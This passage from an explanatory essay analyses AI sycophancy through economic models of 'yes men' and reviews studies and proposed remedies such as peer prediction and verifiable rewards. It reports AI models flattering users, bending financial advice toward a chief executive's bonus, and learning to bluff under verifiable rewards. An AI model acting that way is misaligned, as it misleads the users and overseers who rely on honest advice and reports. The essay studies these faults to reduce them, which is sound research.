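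The sycophancy seems to come from the models that wrote the training data. In about half of the pairs, a large model wrote the preferred answer and a small, far less sycophantic model wrote the rejected one. When the researchers swapped the labels on these pairs, the trained model's sycophancy rate was 0.6% instead of 35%. The trained model evidently picked up the large model's sycophancy from answers that were not themselves sycophantic. This explanation doesn't require raters to judge answers against their own opinions or to enjoy agreement.

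The imitation account is therefore strong for these models, but human ratings may still be the original cause. Other AI models wrote much of the fine-tuning data, and those models had been through preference training themselves. A model that imitates a sycophantic one becomes sycophantic without being rewarded for it. Yang, Zehr and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot trace this influence.

The preference training in these experiments also involved few human opinions. For OLMo 3, an AI judge compared some answers, and a rule that favoured the larger model decided many other comparisons. Tülu 3 relied on an AI judge too. The experiments show that sycophancy can arise without a human rater, but they provide little evidence of how much human raters add to it. Most of the models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

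### Loyalty to a boss's interests

The experiment by So and Imas on the chief executive's bonus takes a different approach to the comparison by giving AI models an actual boss. In each of the 5,757 trials, two sentences in the model's standing instructions specified whether it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. Every model received the same instruction to be objective. The company was on course to reach the profit target for the bonus in half the trials and $30,000 short of it in the other half.

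The shortfall increased the recommended cut by 8.1 points under the chief executive, 4.3 under the auditor and 3.5 under the board. The difference between the chief executive and the auditor is not significant at the 5% level, even on a one-sided test (p = 0.065). The difference between the chief executive and the other two combined is clearer, at 4.2 points (p = 0.027). The shortfall had no detectable effect on a decision about buying equipment, which could not affect the bonus.

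The chief executive never expressed a view about the investment, so this is evidence of loyalty to a boss's interests rather than agreement with a boss's opinion. The result also qualifies Du and colleagues' claim that AI sycophancy typically occurs after the user takes a position, because these models responded to a position they could only infer.

Even models that reported to the auditor recommended larger cuts when the bonus was at stake, so the reporting line was not the main influence. In those trials, 41% of their written explanations mentioned the bonus. Five of the eight models showed a significant effect when they reported to the chief executive, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed none. After pilot tests, So and Imas chose the eight to include models that they expected to respond more and less strongly, so the average is not an estimate for AI systems in general.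 In a later test on four models, explicitly telling the models that the bonus must not influence their advice reduced the effect from 9.7 points to 1.9.

The experiment cannot identify the cause, because it varied the instructions but not the training. The pattern could come from ratings that reward pleasing the person in charge, from imitation of business writing in which subordinates look after their superiors, or from mistaking the bonus target for a company goal. Running the same trials on successive checkpoints of an open model would show when in training the loyalty appears.

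## Whether better incentives can restore honesty

### Integrity contracts

In Prendergast's account, the firm has to choose between a hard-working yes man and an honest worker who makes no special effort. But Ewerhart and Schmitz show that under an optimally designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, the worker makes the effort and reports truthfully. The firm then reaches the first best, the outcome it would get if it could observe everything the worker does and knows. On this view, yes men result from badly designed pay, and subjective evaluation alone does not make them inevitable.

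The simplified model can illustrate how such a result is possible, though the scheme described here is not their contract. In the earlier example, the boss could not recover the worker's signal because she did not know the clue. She can learn it by asking him to guess her opinion before he starts work and paying him more the closer he comes. He has only the clue at that point, so he says 16. After the work, he guesses again on the same terms and says 15. She knows that he gives the clue a weight of five sixths in his second guess, so she can recover his signal by computing 6 × 15 − 5 × 16 = 10. Her final error variance is 0.8, compared with 3.47 with the ordinary yes man.

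He has no reason to lie, because lying would only move his guesses further from her opinion. The bonus has to be steep, because with such a good clue his effort barely improves his guess. A risk-neutral worker will accept a steep bonus in exchange for lower base pay, so the bonus costs the firm nothing on average. A worker who dislikes risk, or who cannot pay a penalty when a guess is badly off, would cost more. The scheme is also fragile, because if he picks up another hint about her opinion between the two guesses, she subtracts the wrong clue and misreads his signal.

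AI developers have one advantage over the boss, because they can read, delete or reverse the hints in a prompt, while she cannot see which hints the worker has picked up. A developer can ask a model the same question with and without the user's opinion, and penalize the model if its answer changes more than the opinion justifies as evidence.

Raters could not make this correction alone. A rater who picks the better of two answers gives only a preference, but the correction requires measuring how far the answer moved and estimating how far it should have moved. That estimate depends on how often users are right about that kind of question. Raters could help by writing down their own view before reading the answer, but the developer would still have to calculate the correction. For comments on an essay or advice about a marriage, there is no obvious scale for that calculation.

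### Hiding the evaluator's opinion

A boss can also withhold the clue instead of correcting for it. De Bettignies and Zabojnik work out when a manager should do so, although in their model she is protecting the worker's effort, because his honesty is not in doubt. They assume that her information reduces his cost of effort to a fraction t of what it would have been. She always shares it if t is low enough and always conceals it if t is high enough. In between, she shares it only some of the time.

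Concealment makes workers suspicious of silence. Suppose a manager has information half the time and conceals it half of those times. A worker who hears nothing will think there is a one-in-three chance that the manager knows something, and he will work less hard than if he were sure she didn't. Both can therefore gain if she commits in advance to sharing more often.

In this model, managers with more accurate information share it less, because it is a better substitute for the worker's effort. The yes-man model suggests the opposite. Workers do little harm by agreeing with an accurate boss, so she has less need to hide her opinion to keep them honest.

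In AI training, the effort argument mostly doesn't apply, but the honesty argument still does. A developer could remove stated opinions from training prompts, or send prompts to raters who did not write them and whose views the model cannot guess. Removing opinions loses information, since a patient who suspects a particular illness may have noticed something relevant. It also can't be done when the whole prompt is an opinion and a request for comments on it.

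Hiding opinions during training also would not remove sycophancy that has another source. In Blank and colleagues' study, for example, the source was the sycophantic models whose answers OLMo 3 learned from. Users will also still state their opinions after training.

### Comparing several workers

A firm could rank its workers against each other, but in Nyman and Cummins's model such contests can create yes men. Under some conditions, competition is also part of the remedy. The firm can raise the stakes, hold the contest among people doing similar tasks so that their information overlaps more, or have a committee evaluate them so that no single supervisor's prior opinion counts for much. It can also replace the contest with individual contracts.

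Preference training is already a contest of this kind, in which a rater chooses between two answers to the same prompt. Intensifying the contest does not reliably help, because choosing the best of a larger number of answers, as Shapira and colleagues did, amplifies whatever the reward model already scores highly.

A committee of raters is more promising, but it helps only when fewer than half of raters share the user's mistake. Suppose each rater votes for the answer that matches his or her own belief. If 30% of raters share the mistake, a single rater picks the agreeing answer 30% of the time, while a majority of five picks it only 16% of the time. If 60% share the mistake, the committee does worse than a single rater, picking the agreeing answer 68% of the time instead of 60%.

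The firm could also ignore the boss's opinion and pay two workers for matching each other's reports. This fails if both know the clue. In the running example, a worker with a signal of 10 and a clue of 16 should report 11 if he expects his colleague to report her signal unchanged. If he expects her to reason as he just did, he should report 11.8, and another round of the same reasoning gives 12.5. The reports stop changing only at 16, the value of the clue. Both workers then report what they think the boss believes, though neither is paid for agreeing with her.

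*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts a method called peer prediction, which avoids this problem. Several AI models answer the same question. A separate model, the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer, then reads a second model's answer and revises the estimate. The second model's score is the natural logarithm of the revised probability minus that of the original one. If the probability rises from 40% to 60%, the score is 0.41. If it falls from 40% to 20%, the score is −0.69.

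The expert combines the information, which the two workers did for themselves. If the expert sees the prompt, it can allow for the user's opinion, so a model gains nothing by adjusting its answer for that opinion in advance. A model that only repeats the user's opinion gives the expert no new information and scores about zero. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no model gains by being the only one to depart from it. They also prove that no other equilibrium has a higher average score. The proof assumes that all the models start with the same prior beliefs. When priors differ, an approximate version of the result holds if the pools of models and experts are large and varied.

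In the training experiment, this reward restored most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost through malicious fine-tuning, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. An ordinary AI judge did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size.

Deception of that kind is a different fault from sycophancy, and the guarantee is weaker for sycophancy than it may seem. The scheme rewards honesty if the other models are honest, but models trained in similar ways may all defer to users. If the others repeat the user's opinion, the expert can predict their answers from the prompt, so a single honest model also scores about zero. The scheme would then do little to make the group more honest.

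### Weakening the reward

Prendergast's remedy is flat pay. The nearest equivalent in AI is to train less intensively on ratings, which means a lower β in Shapira and colleagues' formula. In the earlier example, reducing β from 3 to 1 cut the share of agreeing answers from 83% to 40%.

Even β = 0 would leave the share at its starting level of 20%, because the model keeps its earlier behaviour. Prendergast's worker tells the truth once he has nothing to gain from lying, but an AI model has no such default, and the base models that Yao and colleagues tested already moved towards users' claims. Lowering β also reduces the benefits of ratings. If clear answers start at 20% and score one point more than muddled ones, the same reduction in β cuts their share just as much.

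Penalizing agreement directly is more precise. If agreeing answers score one point too many, deducting that point keeps their share at 20% whatever the value of β, and still rewards clarity. But the developer has to know when to deduct it. If raters add a point for agreement whether or not the user is right, the developer can deduct a point from every agreeing answer. If raters reward agreement because they share the user's mistake, the developer should deduct the point only when the user is wrong, and a developer who could already identify those cases would not need the raters.

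### Checkable answers

For some questions, developers do know the correct answer. If the boss could learn X, she would pay the worker according to how close the report was to X, and the best-paid report in the running example would be the honest one, 11. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the AI version, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model produces several answers to a question, and a program called a verifier gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each incorrect answer a reward of 0. Training then makes the correct answers more likely, without using any rater's opinion.

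The evidence that training with verifiable rewards reduces sycophancy is mixed. It is encouraging that the two models stopped yielding on hard logic puzzles when they reasoned at length, because a verifier can mark such puzzles. But that experiment varied the reasoning setting, not the training. When Yang, Zehr and colleagues compared training stages, they found that OLMo 3 became more sycophantic about opinions during the stage with verifiable rewards.

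These findings are compatible because a verifier removes the reward for agreement only on the questions it grades. If those questions contain no user opinions, the model gets no practice resisting such opinions. If they contain hints that are usually right, the model is rewarded for following them, and it may also follow users who are often wrong. To teach resistance, a developer would have to add user opinions to the checkable questions and make them wrong about as often as real users are.

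Verifiable rewards can also encourage a different kind of dishonesty. Admitting ignorance earns 0, so a model with a 10% chance of guessing correctly earns more on average by guessing. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) is about when such training teaches a model to bluff.

Much of the advice people want cannot be objectively verified. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested eleven AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had voted that every poster was in the wrong, but the models told the poster otherwise in 51% of cases on average. A developer could train a model to match the votes, but that would replace the user's opinion with the forum's. The evaluation would still be subjective, and training would still reward the model for guessing what the evaluators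 think.

### Market discipline

*Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of 'Yes Men'* (Block, 2001) argues that competition corrects the problem, because firms that rely on yes men lose money and tend to go bankrupt. Block thinks the real danger is in government, which lacks market feedback.

Competition need not eliminate yes men in Prendergast's 1993 model, because firms already choose the most profitable arrangement available to them and their competitors face the same trade-off. Yes men can make a firm less profitable than it would be in an ideal world without making it less profitable than its rivals. If Ewerhart and Schmitz are right, competition could do more to restore honesty, since a firm that adopted an integrity contract could outperform the others.

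Whether better incentives can make AI more honest depends largely on whether customers notice bad advice. A company that uses a chatbot to forecast sales can eventually check the forecast against actual sales. But someone who asks about a quarrel with a sister may never learn that the advice was poor, and in that respect is more like Block's government than Block's firm.

Customers may also prefer to be flattered. In two experiments by Cheng and colleagues, 1,604 people either read an answer about an invented dispute or discussed a real dispute with a chatbot. Participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. Sycophantic answers also made them more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

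In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people discuss a personal matter with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they wanted to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to praise its objectivity. These preferences were a poor guide to benefit, since in a separate three-week study with 1,364 people, those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those who talked to a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

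Conlon and Schwardmann found less demand for flattery in an experiment where each participant made ten decisions, such as how to invest some money or how much to give a stranger. Participants first stated which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, after talking to a chatbot designed to resemble ordinary commercial ones, or after talking to the same chatbot with an added instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning.

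| | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Extra likelihood of raising an argument if it supported the user's leaning | 29 points | 59 points |
| Share of arguments that supported the user's leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Change in the gap between people with opposite leanings, in standard deviations | −0.22 | −0.03 (not significant) |

People with opposite leanings who decided alone ended up about one standard deviation apart, so the ordinary chatbot closed roughly a fifth of the gap. But of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3% had expected a sycophantic chatbot to push people further apart.

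Participants found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable, by 0.07 and 0.03 points on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though this difference was only weakly significant. Replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 raised the share who wanted the same chatbot again by more than 5 percentage points. Participants were more eager to consult a chatbot on tasks that had a correct answer.

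These results conflict less with the other two studies than they appear to, because the studies made different comparisons. The sycophantic chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' live experiment endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and the chatbot it was compared with endorsed them less often. Conlon and Schwardmann started from roughly the commercial level of agreement and increased it. Existing models may therefore be close to the level of agreement users like best, as Conlon and Schwardmann themselves suggest. The subject matter probably contributes too, since people care more about feeling understood when they talk about a quarrel than when they have money at stake on a forecast.

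If that is right, competition discourages developers from adding flattery but gives them little reason to remove existing flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann's survey of the market is consistent with this. They sent 60 standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, and every model's replies contained more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Sycophancy has risen only slightly since 2024, and the increase is not statistically significant. At that rate, models would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as the experiment's more sycophantic chatbot. The same pattern could arise without pressure from users if the companies train their models in similar ways.
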